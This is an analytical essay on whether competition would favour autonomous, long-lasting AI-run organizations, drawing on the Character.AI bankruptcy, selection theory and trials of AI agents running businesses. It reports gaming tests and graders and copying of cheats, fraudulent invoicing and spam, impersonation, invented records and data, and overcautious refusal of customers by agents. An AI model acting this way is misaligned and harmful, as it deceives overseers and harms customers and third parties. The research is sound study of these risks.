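The recent bankruptcy of Character.AI tested how much say people have when a company's main asset is AI, although people, not AI, ran the company. Its users talk to chatbots that play characters, including friends and therapists. The company faced government investigations, as well as lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

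Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It sought to sell or license substantially all its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The notice set deadlines for bids and for written objections to the court. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the assets included the company's AI models, its training data and its users' private conversations.

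State officials intervened within two days, according to the Oregon justice department's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026). At first they got little. The company's draft sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

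In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as its opening bidder. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and that the proposed agreement did not restrict how it could use the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Department of Justice, 2026) states that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors.

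The judge accepted the opening bid in the sale only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

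Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It is buying Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models, and plans to keep the service running with users' characters and chat histories intact, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a permanent licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The judge still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

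The terms exclude the accounts of users under 18. The attorneys general had asked the court to keep children's conversations out of any sale, but they also wanted to protect chats that current adults had written as minors.

For most adult users, the bankruptcy would change the owner and leave the service much as it was. That supports the view that failure can replace an organization without changing what it does. But officials got an expert review and the name of the buyer's backer, and the final terms were better for children. They had this influence because a court had to approve the sale, and they would not have had it if a competitor had simply won over Character.AI's users.

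The same safeguards might be much weaker in an economy of AI-run companies. Seven weeks passed between the filing and the auction, and Jones thought the court needed longer to establish whether the company had any right to the data behind its models. A judge with hundreds of such cases a month might approve sales as a formality, like the manager who signs four hundred decisions a day. An organization that held its assets in digital currency, like those in Critch's fastest story, might never come before a court.

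### Who founds the replacements

In the model, 20% of new organizations are human-directed, but the real figure could be much higher. AI makes it cheaper to start a business. A baker, for example, can leave the accounts, the website and the ordering to software and still decide what to bake. If people directed 80% of new organizations, they would end up directing 57% of all organizations, even if human-directed ones failed at 15% a year and AI-run ones at 5%. At those failure rates, people would keep a majority as long as they directed more than three quarters of new organizations.

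But people who found an organization don't necessarily direct it. A founder can hand the main decisions to an AI system on the first day, and investors might insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. That would leave fewer people able to start a company or rescue a failed one.

Bankruptcy could bring some organizations back under human direction. Suppose again that 10% of each kind fail every year. If people took over a quarter of the AI-run organizations that failed, and each of these took the place of an AI-run entrant, the human-directed share would settle at 36% instead of 20%. Creditors usually want the highest bid, so people would have to outbid AI-run buyers or have a law that gave them priority.

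Even if every replacement were AI-run, turnover could still get the spectacles buyer safer lenses. The claim that turnover changes nothing that matters is therefore convincing only as a claim about whether humans direct the organizations. But good service might not last, as in the Production Web scenario, where companies serve people extremely well until they no longer need to.

Critch also thinks that some agent-agnostic processes can protect people. He supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, which could help rules keep pace with the technology. A rule giving people the first chance to buy any failed AI-run organization could work similarly, since it would apply whichever company failed.

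## The case that competition would favour autonomous and long-lasting organizations

People would end up directing a much smaller share of organizations if those organizations failed more often than AI-run ones. In the most pessimistic view, competition would cause this difference. Companies that kept people in charge would fall behind AI-run competitors, and other firms would copy the winners. The typical organization would become more autonomous and harder to remove, even if nobody wanted that.

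The argument depends on selection, in which a trait becomes more common because organizations that have it survive, grow or attract more imitators. Economists and sociologists used this idea to explain human firms decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### Survivors that nobody planned

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists could predict what firms will do when managers cannot foresee the results of their choices. He answered that managers don't have to choose well, as long as they choose differently from one another and the firms that lose money go out of business.

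He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although none of the drivers planned it. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, because different drivers can now keep going.

His business example was a rise in wages. Even if no employer changes the size of his workforce, firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. An industry could become more autonomous in the same way, without any manager handing a decision to AI, if some companies were AI-run from the start and failed less often than the others.

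A company needs a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. Alchian compared business to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Suppose one of the two spectacles companies had human managers, who added $3 to the $40 cost of each pair. While glasses sold for $100, the company would earn $57 a pair and could keep its managers indefinitely. If a price war brought the price down to $41, it would lose $2 a pair. So the competition that lowers prices for buyers also removes the profit that lets a company employ people it doesn't need. The managers could stay only if they saved the company more than they cost by preventing mistakes, or if buyers would pay extra for glasses from a company run by people.

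### Three conditions for selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ in some trait.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
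- Unequal success: some variants spread faster than others.

Bakery chains could meet all three conditions. Some chains let software close a shop, and others require a manager's signature. A chain usually keeps its arrangement from one year to the next and passes it on to new branches, and a competitor may copy it. If chains that don't require a signature open more branches, the requirement becomes rarer. Inheritance only requires that the later version be similar to the earlier one, so the process doesn't need to resemble birth.

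Hendrycks also gives a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must help cause the success. For example, AI-run companies might be concentrated in an industry that happened to be booming. Their share of the economy would rise, but not because of their autonomy, and it would stop rising when the boom ended.

In the future Hendrycks describes, people at first check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the system vaguer tasks, such as designing a new marketing campaign from past successes, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies also give their systems different limits. One tells its system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has all of the first's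 options and a few more, so it will tend to do better wherever detection is unlikely.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, made a similar argument about minds that people might one day copy onto computers. Such a mind could outsource its arithmetic to specialist software, then its writing, and finally its decisions about its own life. Minds that preferred to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, would lose out to more efficient ones. Bostrom described this outcome to undermine the confidence that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good, and did not predict that it would happen.

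A company that hands over one decision after another resembles the outsourcing minds Bostrom describes. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI agents, expects some institutions to become hybrids of people and AI, and others to consist only of agents where agents outcompete people on speed or cost.

### Why a good firm is hard to copy

Human firms also vary and compete, yet large differences in efficiency between them last a long time, and the best ones do not take over one industry after another. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why the best-run company of fifty years ago has not filled the economy with its descendants.

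Branwen answers that companies vary and some fail, but they cannot replicate themselves. A large company can set up a new division that turns out nothing like its parent, and a firm it buys keeps its own character. It may not even copy itself from one decade to the next, because it grows sluggish as it ages. Franchises are a partial exception. A burger chain can open thousands of nearly identical restaurants because it has written instructions for running one, but it has no such instructions for its head office.

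Bankruptcy is also hard to learn from. A company may make millions of decisions over its life, and going bankrupt shows only that something went wrong. The cause might have been the wrong accountant, too little research or a war on another continent. If many companies act in different ways, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors, but Branwen calls learning this way horrifically expensive and slow.

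Software might remove the obstacle to copying. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies in which AI systems do every job. Such a company could copy its best engineer, including skills the engineer never wrote down. It could also copy a whole team that works well together for a thousand projects. Copies of the AI chief executive could oversee every product and answer every customer. The most successful arrangement would become a template for new organizations. Patel gave only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

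Copying would also make it easier to learn why an organization fails. An owner could open a hundred identical AI-run shops, require human approval in fifty, and compare the profits after a year. A firm staffed by people can't run that test cleanly because no two of its shops have the same staff.

Companies would still find it hard to copy their rivals. Patel points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but cannot get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it, without theft. A template might therefore spread mainly inside the company that owned it, in which case selection would work more through that company's steady growth than through imitation by its rivals.

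Accurate copying does not by itself favour autonomy. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could almost eliminate accidental changes in digital copies. If a template required a person to approve every shop closure, each copy would keep that rule as faithfully as the recipes. The rule would become rarer only if organizations without it did better. Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent such variants, because new combinations of parts behave unpredictably and systems change as they learn.

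### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates the effect of unequal success from the effect of imperfect copying. Both Hendrycks and Branwen refer to it. In words, the average level of a trait changes for two reasons. Organizations with more of the trait may grow faster, and organizations may gain or lose the trait between one round and the next. In symbols,

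Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] ÷ w̄

Here z is an organization's level of the trait, w is the factor by which it grows, and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and the trait, which is positive when organizations with more of the trait grow faster. E(w × Δz) is the average across organizations of each one's change in the trait multiplied by its growth.

Take 100 firms that each produce one unit of output. Forty are autonomous, with z = 1, and sixty are human-directed, with z = 0, so the average z is 0.4. In one round the autonomous firms grow by a factor of 1.25 and the others stay level. Output rises from 100 to 110, so average growth is 1.1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

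Cov(w, z) = (0.4 × 1.25) − (1.1 × 0.4) = 0.06

If every firm stays as it was, the second term is zero, and

Δz̄ = 0.06 ÷ 1.1 = 0.0545

Autonomous firms now produce 50 of the 110 units of output, so their share rises from 40% to 45.5%.

Now suppose that 12% of autonomous output returns to human direction at the end of the round, perhaps because owners take back control. The second term becomes 0.4 × 1.25 × (−0.12) = −0.06, which cancels the first. Six of the 50 autonomous units switch, leaving 44 autonomous units out of 110, or 40%. If the same percentage switches in every round, the autonomous share stays at 40%.

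The equation also explains why selection changes human firms so little. Suppose the forty faster-growing firms had an excellent working culture instead of autonomy, and their output grew by a quarter in a round, from 40 units to 50. If a fifth of that output lost the culture in each round, as founders left and new staff arrived, 40 units out of a total of 110 would still have it. The culture's share would fall from 40% to 36%, despite the faster growth. Software that kept its working habits when copied would avoid this loss.

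However, the equation holds whatever the numbers are, so it gives no reason to think that autonomous firms would grow by 25%, or grow faster at all.

None of the sixty human-directed firms in the example shrank. Bostrom distinguishes being outcompeted in this sense, as a falling share of a growing total, from losing one's resources and dying out. He thought even a falling share would be a disaster in the very long run, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go elsewhere. The difference matters a great deal to someone who runs a bakery today, because a bakery that keeps its customers can ignore a boom in AI-run logistics unless the boom raises its rent and electricity bill.

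### From a tenth of output to half

How much time people would have to respond depends on the growth advantage. Let p be the autonomous share of output and s the yearly difference in growth rates between autonomous and human-directed firms. The ratio p ÷ (1 − p) then grows at the rate s. To go from 10% of output to half, the ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 1, which is a ninefold increase. With continuous compounding this takes

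t = ln 9 ÷ s ≈ 2.2 ÷ s

Autonomous firms would need about 44 years with an advantage of 5 percentage points a year, or 4.4 years with an advantage of 50 points. If they started from 1% of output instead, they would need 92 years or 9.2 years.

Selection among human firms has usually been slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, warns that founding, failure and internal change all take time. The firms that exist at any moment may therefore look quite different from the ones selection would eventually produce. Hendrycks expects AI to evolve much faster, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in the time a person takes to grow up.

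That speed applies to software more than to the rest of a business. An AI-run bakery chain could revise its management software a thousand times in an afternoon but would still have to wait for a builder to install an oven. An advantage of 50 points a year is much easier to imagine in businesses like advertising or trading, where almost all the work happens on computers.

Bostrom thought competitors who expected to lose might give up their costly habits before anyone overtook them. For example, an owner who believed human dispatchers would eventually be replaced might dismiss hers this year, while her firm was still profitable.

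### Profit, autonomy and persistence

Markets reward profit directly, because a company that keeps losing money eventually has to close. They reward autonomy only where it raises profit, and whether it does today is far from settled. For example, a bakery chain that dismissed its human buyers and then ordered ten times too much flour would be less likely to survive, even though it had become more autonomous.

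Long-lasting organizations can become more common even if no organization grows or copies another. Suppose 100 organizations start together, and half of them have a 20% chance of failing each year while the other half have a 5% chance. After ten years, about 5 of the fragile ones and 30 of the sturdy ones are left. The sturdy ones now make up about 85% of the survivors, up from 50% of the group at the start.

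The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organizations that last tend to be hard to change. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) summary of the theory, an organization has to perform reliably and account for what it does, as when a clinic shows that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. This requires a structure that stays much the same over time, so the organization formalizes its goals and standardizes its routines, which makes it difficult to change. If it tries to change its core, it becomes more likely to fail. The theory therefore treats resistance to change, which it calls inertia, as partly a result of selection.

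Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, formalized the idea as a theorem that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. The pressure is stronger when organizations are intricate and their structure is opaque. AI-run companies may be both, since nobody can read a business plan from the numbers inside a neural network. But an AI system might also understand its own organization better than a human board does, which would make change safer. Real economies are also not closed, because new firms keep entering, and these have had no time to become rigid.

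An organization can also last a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. Similarly, if people founded millions of AI-run organizations, a few would last a very long time by chance alone.

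Some traits help an AI system persist without making it more profitable, even if the system has no wish to survive. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a company's daily operations. An owner cutting costs will replace the first system before the second. If a bakery chain's system handles the payroll, leases and flour orders, the owner may keep it even when a better one is available.

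An organization can also be short-lived while its template lasts. AI software could found companies every September to sell Halloween costumes, dissolve them in November, and found new ones the next September with the same suppliers, prices and lease terms. If each year's companies earned enough to found 10% more the following year, a hundred companies would become about 260 in ten years. Hendrycks gives a biological parallel, the worker bee that dies when it stings an intruder but protects a hive full of its relatives.

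Whether failure limits AI-run organizations depends more on whether their templates survive than on whether individual companies do. When a human firm closes, its staff scatter and much of their shared knowledge is lost. When an AI-run company is recorded as bankrupt, its template could be used to start another the next morning under a different name.

### Cheating that spread by imitation

A trait can also spread without any organization failing, because managers copy what seems to work. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and noted that people who imitate badly sometimes innovate by accident. In recent experiments, AI systems also copied cheating from one another.

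Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer.

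Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each piece of code accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment showed that most of this increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

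Catching cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

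Seeing the cheat was enough for these agents to copy it, even though none of them went out of business or had offspring and the models' training did not change. Companies might learn from one another in the same way. If a rival sold lenses with a harmful coating and made money, an AI-run spectacles company would learn that the method works and that nobody has stopped it.

But the habit did not last well. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted did go on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Cheating spread quickly between neighbours but hardly at all to successors, much as a human firm's good culture can fail to outlive its founders.

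Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent, without help, discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure.

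Agents that copy a cheat may have been inclined to cheat already. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about agents that swapped exploits on a message board, since they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The doubt also applies in part to Vaid's main model, which in one experiment cheated 44% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat. But a single accepted cheat raised the rate to 96%, so the example still made a large difference.

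### Human designers and paying customers

People build AI systems and decide which ones to keep, so they could select for obedience. *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's philosophical examination of Hendrycks's argument, describes the drives he predicts, such as self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources, as typical of evolved creatures. Sheepdogs also evolved, but shepherds chose which dogs would breed and preferred obedient ones.

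Hendrycks replies that people who seem to be in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a manager picks the most profitable AI system because her company would otherwise fail, her choice has much the same result as natural selection. If she picks a more obedient system that earns less, somebody else will pick the more profitable one.

The strength of Hendrycks's reply depends on how much profit a company can afford to give up. A spectacles company that makes $1 profit a pair has almost no choice, while one that makes $60 can keep both an obedient system and human managers. The reply is therefore strongest in the markets where buyers get the lowest prices. It also leaves out how few companies develop the leading models. If a few developers trained their models to resist bad examples, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests, thousands of organizations would inherit the trait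 without choosing it.

People could also change which traits competition favours. Bostrom suggested taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidizing those who kept doing it themselves, and legal rules on approval or liability could have a similar effect. But he thought selection would then reappear at a higher level, such as between countries. A country that taxed AI-run companies would grow more slowly than one that did not, and in the long run would lose influence or drop the tax.

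He concluded that only a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution permanently. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. This remedy is hard to reconcile with pluralism, because a singleton by definition has no independent rival. Treaties between the largest economies might provide some of that control at less risk, provided the countries outside them stayed small.

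Customers also influence selection. Usefulness to the user is the first trait on Hendrycks's list of those that help an AI system spread. In his account of web browsers, Microsoft had made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but it became slow and unsafe, and people left it for browsers such as Google's Chrome. Users got a better product, and the winning design spread to Microsoft, which now builds its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

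Patel similarly expects markets to keep selecting the institutions that best produce valuable goods and services. If that is right, competition could make organizations both more autonomous and more useful. It would then protect buyers, as some people expect, and also remove human managers, as others expect.

The weak point is that buyers reward what they can see. Hendrycks lists the appearance of usefulness right after usefulness itself, and appearance also helps a product sell. A lens coating that makes glasses look clearer in the shop will spread even if it harms the eyes ten years later, unless someone tests it and buyers hear about the result.

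### When conditions change

Long-lasting organizations can become badly suited to their environment. A company that sends all its drivers down the one road with petrol stations will be in trouble when the stations move to another road. Alchian observed that success often depends on abandoning a rule at the right moment. People who do so are called innovators if they prosper and reckless if they fail.

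An AI-run organization might escape this problem more easily than a human one. Changing a human firm's core routines means retraining staff who may not want to change. An AI-run chain of shops could try a new routine in three of them and, if it worked, copy it to the other three hundred overnight. It could be reliable from day to day and still change quickly, which is hard for human firms. In that case, the theory of inertia would be of little use in predicting how long AI-run organizations last.

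Hendrycks points out that a competitor may find a flaw that identical copies all share, so a system that spreads well would probably produce similar variants of itself instead of perfect clones. If exact copies of one template filled a whole industry, they could all fail at about the same time.

Such a failure would give people an opening only if human-directed organizations still existed. In Alchian's story, some of the stranded drivers can move again when petrol comes to their road because they are still there in their cars. Similarly, a few human-run bakeries whose owners had accepted a modest profit could expand if AI-run chains all failed at once or if a new law made human approval valuable. If the last of these bakeries had closed twenty years earlier, the chains' customers would have to wait for people to relearn the business, and another AI-run chain would probably reach those customers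 first.

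## Whether human direction is a competitive handicap

Competition pushes people out of organizations only if the organizations that keep people in charge do worse than the others. Critch and Hendrycks both assume they will. Since 2025, several companies have put AI systems in charge of businesses with real money. These are the first practical tests of that assumption.

### What approval costs and what it saves

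Suppose an AI system orders supplies for a bakery chain, and a manager checks every order before it goes out. The chain has to pay the manager, and a shop sometimes runs out of flour while its order waits. The manager also makes mistakes, such as cancelling an order that a shop needed. In return, the manager catches some of the system's errors.

Let q be the chance that the system gets an order wrong, L the loss from a wrong order, and d the share of wrong orders that the manager catches. Let w be the cost of the manager's time and the delay, f the chance that the manager cancels a sound order, and G the loss when that happens. Checking pays if

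q × d × L > w + (1 − q) × f × G

Suppose the system gets 2% of orders wrong, a wrong order costs $400, and the manager catches three quarters of them. Checking then saves 0.02 × 0.75 × $400 = $6 an order. If time and delay cost $4 an order, and the manager cancels 1% of sound orders at a loss of $50 each, checking costs about $4.50 an order. The chain is about $1.50 an order better off with the manager.

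If a better AI system halves the error rate, checking an order saves only $3 but still costs $4.50, so the manager loses the chain $1.50 an order. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1.5%, so the same manager can go from an advantage to a handicap from one year to the next.

A person can also help a business in ways other than catching errors. Some customers and lenders trust a business more if a person is accountable for it, and many contracts require a person who can sign them.

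But a company can choose what to check. At the lower error rate, checking all 100 orders saves $300 and costs $450. If the ten largest orders account for half of the expected losses, checking only those saves $150 and costs $45. A human-directed organization needs people only for the main decisions, so it could let the flour orders go through unchecked and still have a person decide which shops to close. Human direction is a handicap only if even these few checks cost more than they save.

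How much human direction handicaps a company depends partly on the company's size. An owner who costs $200,000 a year adds 1% to the costs of a company that spends $20 million a year. If a price war cuts margins to 1%, that could be the whole profit. For a company a hundred times larger, the same owner adds 0.01%.

### New businesses without human managers

Andon Labs tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three leading AI models each founded five real businesses and tried to make as much profit as possible. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business started on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The models chose what to sell, but it had to be something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. They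 had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send sales messages to strangers.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

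The real losses were larger, because these figures leave out the cost of running the models.

Astra came first by doing almost no business. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had calculated doing nothing would be most profitable. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, attributes Astra's view more to pessimism than to data.

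Claude ran five businesses, which sold products such as energy reports for builders and printed funeral programmes. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The businesses spent roughly $1,700 and earned $698. At the human rate, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even before the cost of filling the extra orders and running the model. Claude was clearly worse at selling than people usually are, but a modest improvement would have changed the result.

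The models also had trouble with tasks designed for people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help although the rules allowed none. Claude would not enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Gemini twice made one up. A human owner could have dealt with these forms in minutes. That advantage depends on current websites and laws, and it would shrink if those allowed AI systems to be customers.

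No human founders took part for comparison. Most businesses lose money in their first three days whoever runs them, so the losses alone do not show that a human manager would have helped.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with far fewer rules. Seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Running them cost about $2,800, and they spent another $360 on real purchases. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

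One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit people's code. When email providers limited its messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to customers itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices. It had also collected job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent the job seekers so many offers that one complained publicly. The people at Bottleneck Labs stopped both models and voided the invoices.

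Any manager who read the invoices would have stopped them, which would have protected the strangers but earned the business nothing. If a few recipients had paid, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven. In the bakery formula, L includes only losses that fall on the company, and only those losses affect how well it competes. A check that protects outsiders therefore looks like a pure cost to the business, unless a court, a bank or a payment company makes it pay for the harm.

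Starting a business from nothing might be unusually hard for AI, but taking over an existing one did not help much in an earlier trial by the same company. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an OpenAI model ran a working phone app for 24 hours. It improved the code and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

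### A shop that improved and a café that struggled

Longer trials give AI systems time to learn a business and their owners time to fix the set-up. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began with a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers for about a month. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

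The shop lost money. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a staff discount even though nearly every customer was on the staff, agreed to stop when someone pointed this out, and started again within days. Anthropic wrote that it would not have hired Claudius, but expected better tools and models to fix most of these failures. It added that AI would not have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, but would only have to match human performance at a lower cost.

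The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published six months later, reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and also had shops in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making it follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before answering a customer. It also helped that customers grew tired of pestering it for discounts.

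People still had to step in. Claudius and the AI system above it were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and it had to check with a person before making any purchase. The improved shop is therefore stronger evidence that AI can run most of a small business under human supervision than that it could do so without supervision.

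Anthropic also tried a cheaper supervisor, a second AI system called Seymour Cash, which served as Claudius's chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the business may have become profitable despite Seymour, which shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. Such a supervisor costs little but catches few errors, so d in the formula is small. A company that wanted to replace its human managers would need AI reviewers that make different mistakes from the systems they review.

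By June 2026, Andon Labs thought the vending business no longer needed people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes its co-founder Lukas Petersson, who doubted that "humans can do much better". He expected AI to be able to replace people entirely in a company like Walmart in about two years, and in health care in about five. Andon Labs builds and runs AI-run businesses, so it has reason to be optimistic, and Petersson said the systems did worse as operations became more complicated. When about 25 journalists sent requests to one of its agents at the same time, the agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the event.

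Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Luna makes the business decisions, but Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna might have found it harder to recruit workers without a human-run company behind the job. If so, the shop has benefited from some of the trust that human direction provides.

The company's café in Stockholm is a harder test because it involves perishable food, suppliers and city regulators. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed it since April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks, when the café took in more than $4,000. Mona hired two baristas, sold a customer 300 coffees for $952 to give away, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a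 kitchen without a stove, missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, and impersonated two employees in emails to the city.

The headline soon looked premature. In mid-May, Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made only $5,700 in sales. Some of that money went on setting up the café, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Andon Labs suspected that Mona placed unnecessary orders because it could no longer see its earlier ones. In November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

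Software costs almost nothing compared with human managers in a business with many customers, which is the usual argument for removing them. But an AI manager can also be too expensive for a café that sells nine coffees a day.

### Whole years in simulation

Real businesses take years to show whether they will last, so some researchers use simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515.

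The related model GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 from a starting balance of $500, 50% more than its predecessor, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5. In the first version of the simulation, a human player earned only $844, according to the company IntuitionLabs, and several models did much better. The later version has different rules, so the scores are not directly comparable.

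Some of this profit might not exist in a real market. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better terms. Real suppliers could sue or stop delivering.

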